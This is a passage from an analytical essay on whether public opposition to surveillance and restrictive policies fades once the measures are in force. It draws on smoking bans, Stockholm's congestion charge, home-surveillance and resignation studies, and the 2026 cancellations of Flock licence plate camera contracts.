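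But a policy that was "already in force" existed only in a text that participants had just read. The Germans in the speed-limit experiment hadn't spent a year driving under a general motorway limit, because Germany didn't have one. This makes the result less realistic but more informative about causes. Neither habituation nor good experiences with the policy can explain the lower anger, since participants had never lived under it. Some may still have reasoned that a rule that had lasted a year couldn't be too bad.

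None of the experiments was about monitoring. A speed limit may bring speed cameras with it, but the participants were reacting to the limit.

### When people resist and when they rationalize

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) argue in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that people's response to a restriction depends on whether it is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent. People rationalize an absolute restriction, talking themselves into accepting it, but they resist one that is partial or temporary, or that someone might still block or repeal.

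In the first experiment, 76 students read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and a third that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for it, which was likely. Compared with the first group, students told the change was certain were more favourable to lower limits, and those told it was likely were less favourable. The second difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Only students who drove often showed either effect.

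The second experiment involved 258 Americans and a ban on using a phone while driving. Participants who thought the ban was certain said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. Those who thought officials might vote the ban down said that using a phone mattered more, even when the chance of defeat was small.

Half of the participants read the same text about India, and they showed none of these effects. Laurin and colleagues included India to test a rival explanation, which resembles Eugene Volokh's argument that people infer from a rule's existence that it is probably justified. If participants had only been making that inference, they should have made it about an Indian ban too. The control is imperfect, because an American might think that an Indian law shows little about the dangers of phones on American roads. But the result suggests that people were protecting themselves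 from an unpleasant thought rather than learning something about the ban.

Certainty might also explain why opposition persisted in Spain, where the smoking ban was partial rather than absolute. Laurin and colleagues add that people might not rationalize even an absolute restriction if it were sudden or abhorrent enough, such as the American government deciding to arrange all marriages.

### The first few days

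Laurin's later paper, *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), reports three field studies of real measures in the days just before and after they began. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes the studies in more detail.

Laurin used Facebook advertisements to survey San Francisco residents about a ban on the sale of plastic water bottles, some on the Tuesday before it began and others on the Tuesday after. Those surveyed afterwards were more positive about the ban, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

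Laurin asked smokers in Ontario how much of their smoking they did in various places, including parks and restaurant patios, where a new law was about to forbid it. She asked again later, questioning some smokers just before the law took effect and others after. The first group gave much the same figures as they had originally. The second group said they had done a smaller share of their smoking in the forbidden places than they had originally reported. Laurin thinks they may have adjusted their memories so that the law seemed like less of a loss.

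The third study asked 621 Americans for their opinion of Donald Trump's first presidency in December 2016, again in the week before the inauguration, and again in the three days after it. Opinions improved after the inauguration, even among people who had preferred another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly that day. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that this happened whether or not participants had recently learned something that changed their view of him. Laurin's explanation is that the presidency had come to feel real to them.

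These changes are too quick for habituation, and people had hardly any time to see results, so at least some of the fall in opposition has nothing to do with how well a measure works. This supports the second premise of the worry about normalization, that people adapt without having judged the measure and agreed with it. Laurin concludes that polls taken before a new policy overestimate how much opposition there will be afterwards. This is a poor reason for officials to ignore early objections. A bad policy would probably get the same boost as a good one, so later approval is poor evidence that the objectors were wrong. The studies also stop after a few days, so we don't know whether the improvement lasts.

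### The Stockholm congestion charge

Stockholm has much longer records, and its measure involves actual monitoring. In January 2006 the city began charging drivers €1 to €2 each time they crossed into or out of the inner city on a weekday, using cameras to photograph their number plates. Eliasson (2014) explains in *The Stockholm congestion charges* that the cameras were originally a back-up for electronic tags in the cars. They worked so well that when the charge became permanent, the authorities abolished the tags and relied on cameras alone.

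Stockholm's congestion charge began as a very unpopular seven-month trial. The city's mayor had promised no road tolls before the 2002 election, but her party then agreed to the trial in return for the Green party's support. The charge stopped at the end of July 2006, residents voted on it in September, and it returned permanently in August 2007. The table shows the share of residents in favour, according to Eliasson and to *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012). The two sources' figures differ slightly.

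| When | Eliasson | Börjesson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2004, trial planned | 43% | 40% |
| Just before the trial | 34% | 36% |
| During the trial, 2006 | 53% | 52% |
| Referendum, September 2006 | 53% | 53% |
| December 2007, charge permanent | 65% | 66% |
| May 2011 | | over 70% |
| Late 2013 | 72% | |

Support fell as the start approached and rose once the trial was running. That fits Granulo and colleagues' account, but there are two reasons to think other factors also played a part.

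During the trial, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and queues shrank across the city. According to Eliasson, these improvements were much larger than most people had expected. Many residents therefore had good reason to change their minds. They could also compare the city during the charge with the city after the charge stopped.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons's theory about certainty also makes the wrong prediction here. Stockholm's charge began as a seven-month trial with a referendum at the end, which is far from an absolute restriction. On their theory, residents should have kept resisting until the vote. Instead, support rose by between 16 and 19 points during the trial, enough for a narrow majority. Perhaps the charge felt real enough once drivers were paying it, or perhaps the shorter queues persuaded them despite the uncertainty.

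Still, the charge's results can't fully explain the change in opinion. Support fell and then rose among people who often paid the charge, people who seldom did and people without a car. The dip before the trial was deepest among those who didn't expect to pay. Börjesson and colleagues cite research showing that even people who didn't believe the charge reduced traffic became less negative about it. They think some of these people had accepted the charge as unavoidable, while others had found its drawbacks smaller than they feared.

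People also forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29% of voters told pollsters that they intended to vote yes and had become more positive during the year. In 2007, only 13% of voters remembered becoming more positive during 2006, fewer than the 19% who must have moved to yes between 2005 and 2006. This is one more reason to be wary of recall questions like the one in Axis Communications' survey about cameras, although in Stockholm the error hid a real change.

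The increase in support wasn't permanent either. In January 2016 Stockholm raised the peak charge by 75% and began charging on a bypass that had been free. Börjesson's *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* finds that support then declined after almost a decade of growth. The same thing happened in Gothenburg, which introduced a charge in 2013 and raised it two years later. People had accepted a particular charge, and they objected again when it changed.

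Stockholm's congestion charge is also a success that researchers have studied closely. Manchester and Edinburgh tried to introduce charges and failed, so nobody knows whether their residents would have come to accept them too.

### Does this apply to monitoring?

The Stockholm polls were about paying to drive, not about photographing cars. A driver who liked the shorter queues might have voted yes while disliking the cameras. Eliasson mentions research in which people who disliked congestion charges also tended to dislike speed cameras, but that doesn't show how opinions of the Stockholm cameras changed. The evidence for monitoring is therefore indirect, and there are several reasons to expect opinions of it to follow a different pattern.

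The benefits of a smoking ban or a road charge are easy to notice. Anyone in a Scottish office could tell that the air was cleaner. A licence plate reader might help the police find a stolen car, but most residents would only hear about it if the police told them, and the police have little reason to publicise searches that led nowhere. In Granulo and colleagues' experiment on benefits, participants became less resistant after reading what the government hoped to achieve, even though they had no evidence that the policy worked. An operator could likewise promote the hoped-for benefits of a camera network before it had helped to solve any crimes.

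People also know when a smoking ban starts, but they may not know that they are being monitored. Reactance depends on a person believing that something has threatened her freedom, so a hidden system provokes none at first. A poll taken when San Diego installed its streetlight cameras would have found little opposition, and one taken four years later would have found more, whereas in Stockholm opposition fell.

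Monitoring also distributes harm differently from a smoking ban, which inconveniences all smokers in much the same way. It may have no noticeable effect on most people but seriously harm a few, such as someone whom an officer follows for private reasons. Most residents would then be like the students in Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons's first experiment who rarely drove and had no strong reaction either way. If so, average opposition to a new camera would start low and have little room to fall, and the people with most to lose would barely affect the average.

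People can care a great deal about a measure that doesn't affect them. Eliasson suggests that Stockholm residents who didn't expect to pay the congestion charge turned against it because of moral arguments. They heard that it was unfair, that drivers were to blame for the city's problems and that politicians had broken a promise. After the referendum, the debate shifted to how to design the charge and spend the money, and feelings cooled. Opposition to monitoring often comes from people who don't expect the police to track them but think it wrong to track anyone. If a city stops debating whether to keep records of people's movements and starts debating how many days to keep them, those people may stop objecting even though they still think the tracking is wrong.

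A measure's uses can also change, which matters more for monitoring than for a road charge. Drivers in Stockholm could see the 2016 increase on their monthly invoices. Residents get no such notice when the police connect plate readers to another database, so they may go on accepting the system without knowing that its use has changed.

Safeguards could also help sustain opposition. San Diego reviews its cameras every year, so none is guaranteed to stay. According to Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons's theory, this should discourage residents from rationalizing the cameras and give opponents a reason to keep objecting. The Stockholm trial is evidence against that, but drivers there got an obvious benefit. The benefits of monitoring are harder to see, so a real chance of cancellation might do more to keep people paying attention.

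Researchers could test some of this by repeating Granulo and colleagues' experiment with licence plate readers. One group would read that the police plan to install the readers in a year, a second that the police installed them a year ago, and a third that the police installed them a year ago but residents have only just found out. If people calm down simply because a measure is in force, the second and third groups should be equally calm. The San Diego case suggests that the third group would be angrier than the second, and perhaps angrier than the first.

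## Habituation and resignation as distinct from agreement

The studies of smoking bans and road charges measured how much people objected before and after a rule came in, but they show less about what replaced the objection. Someone who stops objecting to monitoring may be habituated or resigned to it, may now think of it as normal, or may endorse it. The second premise of the worry about normalization is that endorsement explains little of the change. Hartzog and colleagues treat habituation and resignation as a single process, but studies of people who live with monitoring suggest that the two are different, and that people often change their behaviour as well as their minds.

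### Living with cameras at home

*Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa et al., 2012) describes the Helsinki Privacy Experiment, which monitored people much more heavily than a street camera does. For a year, the researchers recorded ten volunteer households using video cameras with microphones, and logged the residents' use of computers, wireless networks, smartphones, televisions, DVDs and store loyalty cards. The twelve participants, most of them in their twenties, filled in a questionnaire every month and gave interviews.

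All but one of the twelve participants found the monitoring annoying, worrying or worse, according to *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), a press release from Aalto University. One household left after six months because it found the loss of privacy unbearable. For the others, the effects levelled off after about three months. Ten of the twelve eventually said they had got used to the monitoring, and CNN reported that even the people who worried most at the start adjusted to it.

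This isn't quite habituation, because the participants had also changed what they did, which made the monitoring less intrusive. All but one began to hide things from the sensors or do them elsewhere. Some gave up a favourite activity, and some went to internet cafés so that nobody would log their searches. The researchers attribute the levelling off to these changes. A participant may therefore have been calmer partly because the cameras no longer recorded what she most wanted to keep private. An unplanned social event could disrupt the new routines and make the cameras a concern again.

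Oulasvirta and colleagues conclude that people can gradually become accustomed to surveillance "even if they oppose it". That supports the second premise, although the sample was tiny and recruited through an internet advertisement. The people most opposed to the cameras probably never applied, and participants could leave. People who walk under a city's cameras haven't volunteered and can't easily leave, so they might adapt less readily. But a street camera captures much less than one in a living room, so they have less to adapt to.

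CNN reports that the researchers could lower the perceived threat by telling participants who was watching and why. This result fits the second premise less well, because at least some of their calm came from a judgment about the monitoring.

### Getting used to recording other people

Habituation also seems to depend on whether people wear the camera or may be filmed by it. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 525 people in China about glasses with built-in cameras. They assigned 232 people from smart-glasses enthusiast groups to answer as wearers and 293 people from university mailing lists to answer as bystanders. Everyone rated six situations, such as a wearer filming in a shopping mall or a gym, on a scale from one to seven.

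Bystanders' concern averaged 5.1 across the situations, and wearers' averaged 4.6. Wearers who were more familiar with the glasses were less concerned, but bystanders' concern was about the same regardless of familiarity, so the gap between the two groups was widest among the people who knew the glasses best.

Bystanders, though, rated their concern about their own privacy, while wearers rated their concern about affecting bystanders. The survey is therefore better evidence about the people who do the monitoring than about the people they monitor. If the result generalizes, the operators of a camera network may stop worrying about the public's privacy before the public does. But Wang and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so wearing the glasses may have made people less concerned, or less concerned people may have been more likely to buy them.

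Wang and colleagues also asked bystanders what they would do if someone recorded them. In most situations only 10–15% would passively accept it, but in a work meeting 35% would. The people wearing the recording devices in the meeting were colleagues, and Wang and colleagues suggest that people may hold back from resisting at work. If so, the higher rate of passive acceptance in the meeting is a sign of resignation.

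### Relaxing because nothing has happened

*Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 North Korean defectors living in northeast China without legal status. China can send them back, and North Korean agents try to trace them, so they face far greater risks than a resident of San Diego does. Most of the nine who had been in China for at least three years had become less afraid.

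Meng and colleagues distinguish two ways in which this happened. In "adaptive habituation", people learn how the monitoring works and replace general fear with specific precautions. Only two of the nine had done this, through training from aid organisations or their own research. Six showed "erosive habituation", in which people relax because nothing bad has happened, without understanding the risk any better. One person had posted nothing online and added no contacts for the first two years, then gradually became less careful. Asked whether a new understanding had made the risk seem lower, the person said no: "I just got less scared as time went on." The ninth, who had suffered severe persecution in North Korea, stayed vigilant but found it exhausting.

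These numbers are small, and the interviewees were describing their own past. Meng and colleagues could interview only people the authorities hadn't caught. Everyone in the sample could therefore truthfully say that things had gone well so far, and anyone who had relaxed and been caught as a result was missing.

Whether it is reasonable to relax after several quiet years depends on how soon the harm would show up if the danger were real. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that the authorities are tracing people like her, and that if they are, they catch 5% of them each year. Four quiet years are certain if nobody is tracing her and 81% likely (0.95⁴) if somebody is. By Bayes' rule, she should lower her estimate from 50% to 0.81/(1 + 0.81), or about 45%. If the authorities would catch half of the people they trace each year, four quiet years should lower it to about 6%.

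The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argues that people are right to stop worrying when a predicted harm doesn't arrive. This argument works for harms that would be common and quick to appear, but it doesn't work well for an officer who misuses plate data to follow one person, because nearly every other driver would have uneventful years whether or not he was doing it. Records can also cause harm long after they were collected. A driver who has stopped worrying about a plate reader after four uneventful years has learned a little about the risk, but probably less than she feels she has.

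### Doorbell cameras and police cameras

People who get used to one kind of monitoring may become more willing to accept another. Conrey and Haney (2024), in *Understanding Attitudes Toward Police Surveillance*, asked 299 Americans to rate ten police practices from one (totally unacceptable) to five (totally acceptable). They also asked respondents about their use of technologies that collect data, such as social media, fitness trackers and home DNA tests.

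People who used these technologies more were more accepting of police surveillance. Each additional point on the technology scale was associated with 0.44 points more acceptance, after allowing for fear of crime, authoritarian attitudes, age, politics and other factors. Heavier users were also more comfortable with monitoring by companies and private citizens, which was in turn associated with more comfort with police monitoring. This indirect link accounted for about a fifth of the overall association between technology use and acceptance of police surveillance.

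Conrey and Haney recognise at least two explanations for this link. Using the devices may have made monitoring seem normal, or some people may buy more devices because they mind monitoring less in every setting. The second explanation is hard to rule out because respondents could answer that they didn't use a device but would consider it, so the scale measured willingness to use the devices as well as experience with them. The link also didn't appear in an earlier group of 131 students, though they had answered a shorter and less reliable version of the questions.

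The ratings of individual practices are ambiguous in the same way. Public security cameras scored 4.2, plate readers 3.0, and devices that track mobile phones by imitating a phone mast 2.6. This order could reflect habituation, since people have lived with street cameras the longest. Someone who had thought carefully about all three might also rank them this way, because a street camera reveals less about a person than a record of where her phone has been. A better test would be to follow a group of people for a few years and check whether their views of police cameras changed after they bought a doorbell camera.

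### When the common comes to seem right

A person whose norms have changed may notice a camera and approve of it, unlike someone who has got used to it and no longer pays attention. Evan Selinger, a philosopher who co-wrote *Privacy Nicks*, and Judy Rhee argued in 2021 that widespread monitoring produces this kind of approval. On their account, people tend to look more favourably on whatever is widespread, so as monitoring spreads they will come to favour it without having weighed it up. The next, slightly more intrusive system then meets less resistance. They think findings in moral psychology make this more than speculation.

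In experiments published in 2017, the psychologists Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe asked people for the average, ideal and normal amounts of various everyday activities, such as watching television. The "normal" amount usually fell between the average and the ideal, so people's idea of what is normal seems to combine what others do with what they ought to do. Knobe and the historian Henry Cowles contrast this with scientific practice in *The Average Isn't Normal*, noting that scientists routinely compare data with a plain statistical average.

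Suppose people think a town should ideally have 10 cameras and that the average town has 30. They might regard 20 as normal. If the average rises to 90, they might regard 50 as normal while still thinking 10 is ideal. A council's proposal for 50 cameras, which would have seemed extreme before, would then seem moderate.

In 2018 Björn Lindström and colleagues tested moral judgments more directly, in nine experiments. Participants watched other people act generously or selfishly in a game, and the researchers varied how many players did each. Participants judged each kind of behaviour more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when it was common.

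Some legal scholars apply the same idea to particular technologies. Hartzog, in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, argues that even apparently harmless uses of face recognition can start this process. Someone who unlocks her phone with her face might find it less strange when a police camera scans her face. *Surveillance Normalization* (2023), an American law journal article, argues that people who lived with pandemic controls risk coming to favour government surveillance. The surveys of Americans from 2019 to 2021 don't support this, since acceptance of government data collection seems to have fallen.

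Applying the experiments to monitoring also has problems. In a game where most players are selfish, a player who keeps her money is arguably behaving less badly, because nobody is obliged to be the only contributor. Participants may therefore have been reasoning about fairness, not just following the crowd. But the number of towns with plate readers doesn't change what a plate reader does to the people it records. Judging selfishness a little less harshly is also very different from approving of it.

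Norms can also change for good reasons. Many police officers used to regard the recording of their interviews with suspects as an intrusion. Many now think it proper, partly because they learned from being recorded that a recording can protect them against false accusations. How common a practice is can itself be a reason to accept it. If 500 towns have used a device for ten years without a scandal, a resident of another town has some evidence that it can be run safely, provided that a scandal would have been discovered.

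An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would tell participants that either 10% or 90% of towns use plate readers, and that inspectors had found either many abuses or almost none, choosing each claim independently at random. If approval depended mainly on what inspectors found, people would be judging monitoring by its record. If approval rose with the share of towns using plate readers even when inspectors had found many abuses, Selinger and Rhee would be right about monitoring.

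### "Get used to it, I guess"

Dencik and Cable (2017), in *The Advent of Surveillance Realism*, studied why the British public reacted so quietly to Edward Snowden's revelations about the American and British intelligence agencies. In 2015 they held ten focus groups with 52 people in total, chosen to vary in income, age, ethnicity and region. To avoid attracting only people with strong views, they told participants beforehand that the discussion would be about digital media and did not mention surveillance. They also interviewed 11 political activists from organisations such as Greenpeace and the Trades Union Congress.

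Few people in the focus groups knew what Snowden had revealed, and several confused him with other leakers. Many were uneasy about the collection of their data, but hardly anyone used encryption or other protective tools. The most common feeling in all the groups was that monitoring was everywhere and that participants could do little about it. One young man said, "It's just going to happen. Get used to it, I guess."

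Dencik and Cable call this "surveillance realism", in which people worry about data collection but can't picture a society without it. They adapted the term from the writer Mark Fisher's "capitalist realism", the sense that capitalism is the only workable system and that people can't even imagine another. Dencik and Cable conclude that the quiet reaction reflected "resignation, not consent".

The activists knew more but were not much more active. They had long assumed the state was watching them, so the leaks changed little. Several thought secretive tools would conflict with running an open, welcoming organisation, and they left the issue to digital rights groups. Some said they had nothing to hide because they were doing nothing illegal. Activists from Muslim organisations were more cautious, and one advised people to avoid doing anything others could misinterpret.

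Not everyone Dencik and Cable quote is resigned. A man in London said that city people walk past cameras without noticing them, which sounds like habituation. A retired woman in Manchester thought the government had to be "on their toes" in case of trouble, which is closer to endorsement. Dencik and Cable don't count how many people held each view, and focus groups are a poor way to count because members influence one another. The study shows that some people are resigned and how they express it, but not that resignation accounts for most of the silence.

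Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper measured resignation in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), using a telephone survey of about 1,500 American internet users. They classed respondents as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little control over it. This group made up 58% of the sample. In a 2019 article, Draper and Turow used the term "digital resignation" for the condition of wanting to control the information that companies hold about you but feeling unable to. They argued, mainly on theoretical grounds, that companies encourage this resignation, for example with privacy policies full of jargon, because customers who think resistance is pointless don't resist.

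The 58% may overstate resignation, because someone could want control, know that she lacks it and not care very much. The survey was also about marketers, so its results may not apply to government monitoring, where citizens can vote against a council that installs cameras. Even so, the two questions are more useful than a single question about acceptance, because they separate what people want from what they think they can get.

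Whether companies produce resignation matters for accountability, because nobody would be responsible for resignation that simply came from living with technology. Operators who produce it by making their systems hard to understand or objections hard to file also weaken the pressure that might hold them to account. A city could do the same unintentionally by holding hearings when few people can attend.

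### What people stop reading

Resigned people may still protect themselves by changing what they do. In one of Dencik and Cable's groups, a young Muslim woman said she had been afraid to search for ISIS online in case the authorities thought she was going to Syria. A quarter of Americans reported a similar chilling effect to YouGov.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for the same thing in Wikipedia traffic. He chose 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism, which people might worry about being seen reading, and compared monthly views before and after the Snowden revelations of June 2013. Views had been rising before the revelations, then dropped suddenly by roughly 20–30%, depending on the method, and kept falling. Penney's comparison groups of articles didn't show the same pattern. Dencik and Cable also cite a fall in Google searches for privacy-sensitive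 terms after the revelations.

Unlike surveys, traffic data don't depend on people remembering or admitting that they held back. If people had got used to the agencies watching, page views should have recovered within a few months, but they didn't.

But the drop could have other causes. Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent readers to these articles shortly before the revelations. Wikipedia's public statistics at the time also left out visits to its mobile site, so some of the missing readers may have been reading on their phones. Because people moved to phones gradually, this is a bigger problem for the long decline than for the sudden drop. Comparison articles help only if their readers moved to phones at the same rate and responded to the news in the same way. The sudden drop is therefore decent evidence of a chilling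 effect, but the later decline is weak evidence that the effect lasted.

### Telling endorsement from resignation

Endorsement, indifference and resignation come apart only when circumstances change. The table shows what each attitude should lead people to do in three situations.

| What happens | Endorsement | Indifference | Resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An easy way to opt out | Most stay in | Most don't respond | Many leave, if they believe it works |
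| News that someone misused the system | Support falls if the misuse broke the rules they relied on | Some notice the system and start to object | Little surprise |
| A real chance to end the system | They defend it | Most ignore it | They act against it |

Staying in a monitoring system is evidence of agreement only if opting out is free, simple and believable. The defectors in China could not opt out, because many of their phones were registered to employers who could inspect them, so their calm was not a sign that they agreed. In Helsinki participants could leave, and one household did, which makes the silence of the others somewhat better evidence of agreement. Even with a good opt-out, most people keep whatever arrangement they already have. A city that wanted to know whether drivers endorsed its plate readers could ask them to tick "record my car" or "don't record my car" when they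 renewed their registration, with neither box ticked in advance. It should also ask whether the city ought to keep the readers, because a driver might approve of them as a way of catching thieves and still prefer them not to record her.

Researchers should give people good news about a system as well as bad. Someone who endorsed the system because of how it is run should become more favourable if an inspection finds careful handling. To test for changed norms, researchers could also tell residents that most neighbouring towns had given up their cameras because of the cost. Cost has no bearing on whether the cameras are intrusive, so anyone who then turned against them on privacy grounds had probably approved of them because they were common.

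A muted reaction to misuse is hard to interpret because it can come from either resignation or support. The activists whom Dencik and Cable interviewed barely reacted to the Snowden revelations because they had expected them, but a firm supporter who had always assumed there would be a few abuses might barely react either. The difference is that the activists would stop the system if they could.

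Researchers could test that by sending letters to residents at random. Half the letters would say that the council is reviewing its cameras and welcomes comments. The other half would say that the council will hold a binding vote if 5% of residents request one, and would include a prepaid card for making the request. Suppose 2% of the first group write to object and 9% of the second group return the card. The extra 7% disliked the cameras enough to act, but only when acting seemed useful. That 7% would be a minimum estimate of the share of residents who are resigned, because some others would not believe the letter or would lose the card.

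The estimate could also be too high. Reactance tends to be stronger when people think they can still block a measure, so the letter might create opposition among residents who hadn't minded the cameras before. Asking everyone privately about the cameras a few weeks before sending the letters would help detect this. Residents who had said they disliked the cameras, but returned the card only when it could lead to a vote, were resigned. Those who had said they didn't mind, but returned it anyway, changed their minds when they found they had a choice.

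## How opposition returns: the case of licence plate readers

Since 2021, more than 200 American cities and counties have stopped using licence plate readers run by Flock Safety, the Atlanta company that supplied San Diego's. The Flock case is the main counterexample to premise 1 of the worry about normalization, that opposition to a measure falls once the measure is in force. Opposition to Flock was scattered while its cameras spread, and it became a national movement when many of them had been up for years.

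### How the network works

Flock's cameras sit on roadside poles. Each one captures the plate number and characteristics of passing vehicles, according to ABC News' *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (2026). The company says the cameras don't record continuously or identify the people in the vehicles.

Police plate readers can compare each passing plate with a list of wanted vehicles and alert officers to a match. The Los Angeles police use these alerts to look for stolen vehicles and those of wanted suspects, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Council to Review New Police License Plate Camera Contracts* (2026). Officers can also search the stored records later to find out where a car has been.

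Flock used to keep those records for 30 days by default. In the summer of 2026 it cut this to seven, and added an "Evidence Mode" for preserving data that an active investigation needs. A driver who passes four cameras a day would have about 120 records in the system under the old default and 28 under the new one. The shorter period protects her from someone who decides in March to reconstruct what she did in February, but does much less to protect her from an officer who looks up her car every day.

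Police can also search the records of other participating communities, and Jacobs (2026), in *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*, describes the size of this shared network as central to its value. A town with ten cameras can search records from thousands, and officers elsewhere can search records from the town's ten.

Sharing also multiplies the risk of misuse. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody in any given agency will misuse a particular town's records. If only the town's own police can search them, the town can expect one case in a thousand years. If 1,000 agencies can, the chance of at least one case in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the agencies are independent, but even a town with very careful police could face this problem.

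### The spread and the reversal

In *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*, an article for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Centers (2026) argues that Flock sold its cameras too quickly for local officials to examine them. By September 2026, volunteers who map plate readers for the website DeFlock.org had found more than 135,000 in the United States, four in five of them Flock's. The company says more than 5,000 communities use its products.

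Most figures for the reversal come from Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, California. Jacobs reports that by the end of August 2026 the group had counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021. Of these, 165 had done so in 2026, including 90 in August, four times as many as in July. This implies an average of about nine a month in the first half of the year. *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* (2026), from the car news site Jalopnik, also reports that the pace increased tenfold within a couple of months.

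Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* counts suspensions and decisions not to renew as well as terminations. It dates each by the vote or announcement, which may come well before the cameras are switched off. The list is community-maintained, so part of August's jump may reflect more people submitting entries as the campaign drew attention. Politico, as cited by ABC News, found more than 50 cities and counties that had cancelled or deactivated plate readers in 2026. Secure Justice's numbers imply about 75 from January to July. The totals differ, but both show a wave of cancellations.

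The 214 departures are about 4% of the 5,000 communities that use Flock's products. Flock also told Jacobs that new city partnerships in 2026 had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one. Applied to Secure Justice's count of 165, that ratio would mean about 1,650 new partnerships in eight months, a third of the customer base. Outsiders can't check the ratio because Flock didn't say how many customers it had gained. The company may be counting only contracts that ran out, not those that councils ended early.

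The cancellations continued through the autumn. San Diego voted to stop using its readers on 16 November. Headlines collected in DeFlock The USA's *Surveillance Daily* (2026), a bulletin from a campaign against the cameras, reported that in early December the police in Round Rock, Texas, ended their use of plate readers and the city council of Providence, Rhode Island, passed a ban that the mayor promised to veto. That week The Phoenix Focal's *Flock Safety Cuts 28% of Workforce as Cities Cancel Surveillance Contracts* (2026) reported that the company was laying off more than a quarter of its staff and turning to drones. If that local report is right, the layoffs are hard to reconcile with tenfold growth, though a company can gain customers and still spend too much.

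### What set off the cancellations

Immigration enforcement was one trigger. Curl (2026) reports in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* that by mid-July 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union had counted more than 55 localities that had ended Flock contracts within a year over concerns that federal immigration officials were accessing the data. Data sharing makes such access hard for a town to prevent, because federal agents don't need a contract with the town if an officer anywhere in the network can search its cameras and is willing to do it for them.

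Police misuse was another cause of opposition. In August 2026 authorities in Kentucky arrested an officer for allegedly using Flock cameras to track his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times. The same month, the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees over alleged abuse. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026), an article for the cybersecurity news site The Record, lists further cases involving eight officers in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, and one in Lufkin, Texas, who faces 100 felony charges. Investigators could presumably count the Kentucky searches because the system had logged them. The network made abuse easy but also recorded evidence of it, which somebody had to check. Flock's own sanctions were weak. *Flock's CEO says it has never dropped a police customer over abuse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the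 chief executive, Garrett Langley, said the company had never dropped a customer over abuse, though it would drop one that knowingly broke the law.

In Texas, funding was also an issue. The Texas Tribune found that a state agency had quietly taken $30 million from a tax on car insurance to pay for a large network of Flock cameras. On 28 August, just before the story came out, Governor Greg Abbott barred state agencies from spending public money on the cameras. His press secretary spoke of a crackdown on misuse and cited the Lufkin case. El Paso and several smaller places then also ended their contracts.

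The Los Angeles case concerned mistakes. In July 2026, the inspector general for the city's police alleged that in two months officers had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many plates the cameras read. If they read a million a day and wrongly flagged one in 400,000, the police would get two or three false alerts daily, which is close to the inspector general's figure. Even a very accurate system can therefore send officers after innocent drivers every day.

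The police said that month that they wouldn't renew the contract, citing terms that let Flock own the data. The audit may therefore have mattered less than its timing suggests.

### How a settled bargain becomes a new one

The immigration searches are a clear case of function creep, at least in towns that bought the cameras to catch car thieves. The officers who tracked former partners broke the rules, which is a different problem, and the hidden tax money and the false alerts weren't new uses. But any of these could reopen a question that residents had considered settled.

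Suppose a woman accepted her town's plate readers in 2022, knowing that the police would record her car and might find stolen ones. She assumed that local officers would do the searching. In 2026 she learns that officers in other states can search the cameras on her street, and that some do so for immigration enforcement. The cameras haven't changed, and the contract may not have either, but she accepted a different arrangement. Her four years without complaint show how she felt about local police looking for stolen cars, but very little about how she feels about these searches.

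Habituation would give the same result even if she had never thought about the trade. In laboratory studies, a response that has faded with repetition usually comes back when the stimulus changes. Stockholm's drivers likewise became less supportive of their congestion charge when the price rose. But residents get no notice when somebody searches plate records in a new way, so they tend to learn of it only from a journalist, a campaigner or a prosecutor.

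The San Diego case shows that existing rules may already allow a new use. The police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. A department spokeswoman said that internal affairs had used plate readers in six investigations of alleged employee misconduct, and that the policy allowed this because it was never limited to criminal cases, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Raul Campillo, who had voted for the readers, still called the use inappropriate and withdrew his support. The written terms seem to have allowed more than he thought he had agreed to. A narrower policy would have required the police to ask for permission to use the readers this way.

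Artificial intelligence makes it easier to add new uses for licence plate readers, because a software update can change what thousands of installed cameras do. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told reporters that Flock's cameras can now be searched by keyword. He also said that the US Border Patrol uses AI to find suspicious driving patterns in plate data and stops drivers because of them. People who accepted searches for a stolen car may not have accepted searches for anyone whose driving looks suspicious.

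### Did opposition return, or arrive late?

Officials decide whether to cancel a contract, so a cancellation doesn't show that the public changed its mind. Opposition can only *return* if people had accepted the cameras before, and some residents surely never knew that the cameras were there, or what they did. Those residents were in the same position in 2026 as people in San Diego in 2018, when the public first learned about the streetlight cameras, and their anger would not count against premise 1.

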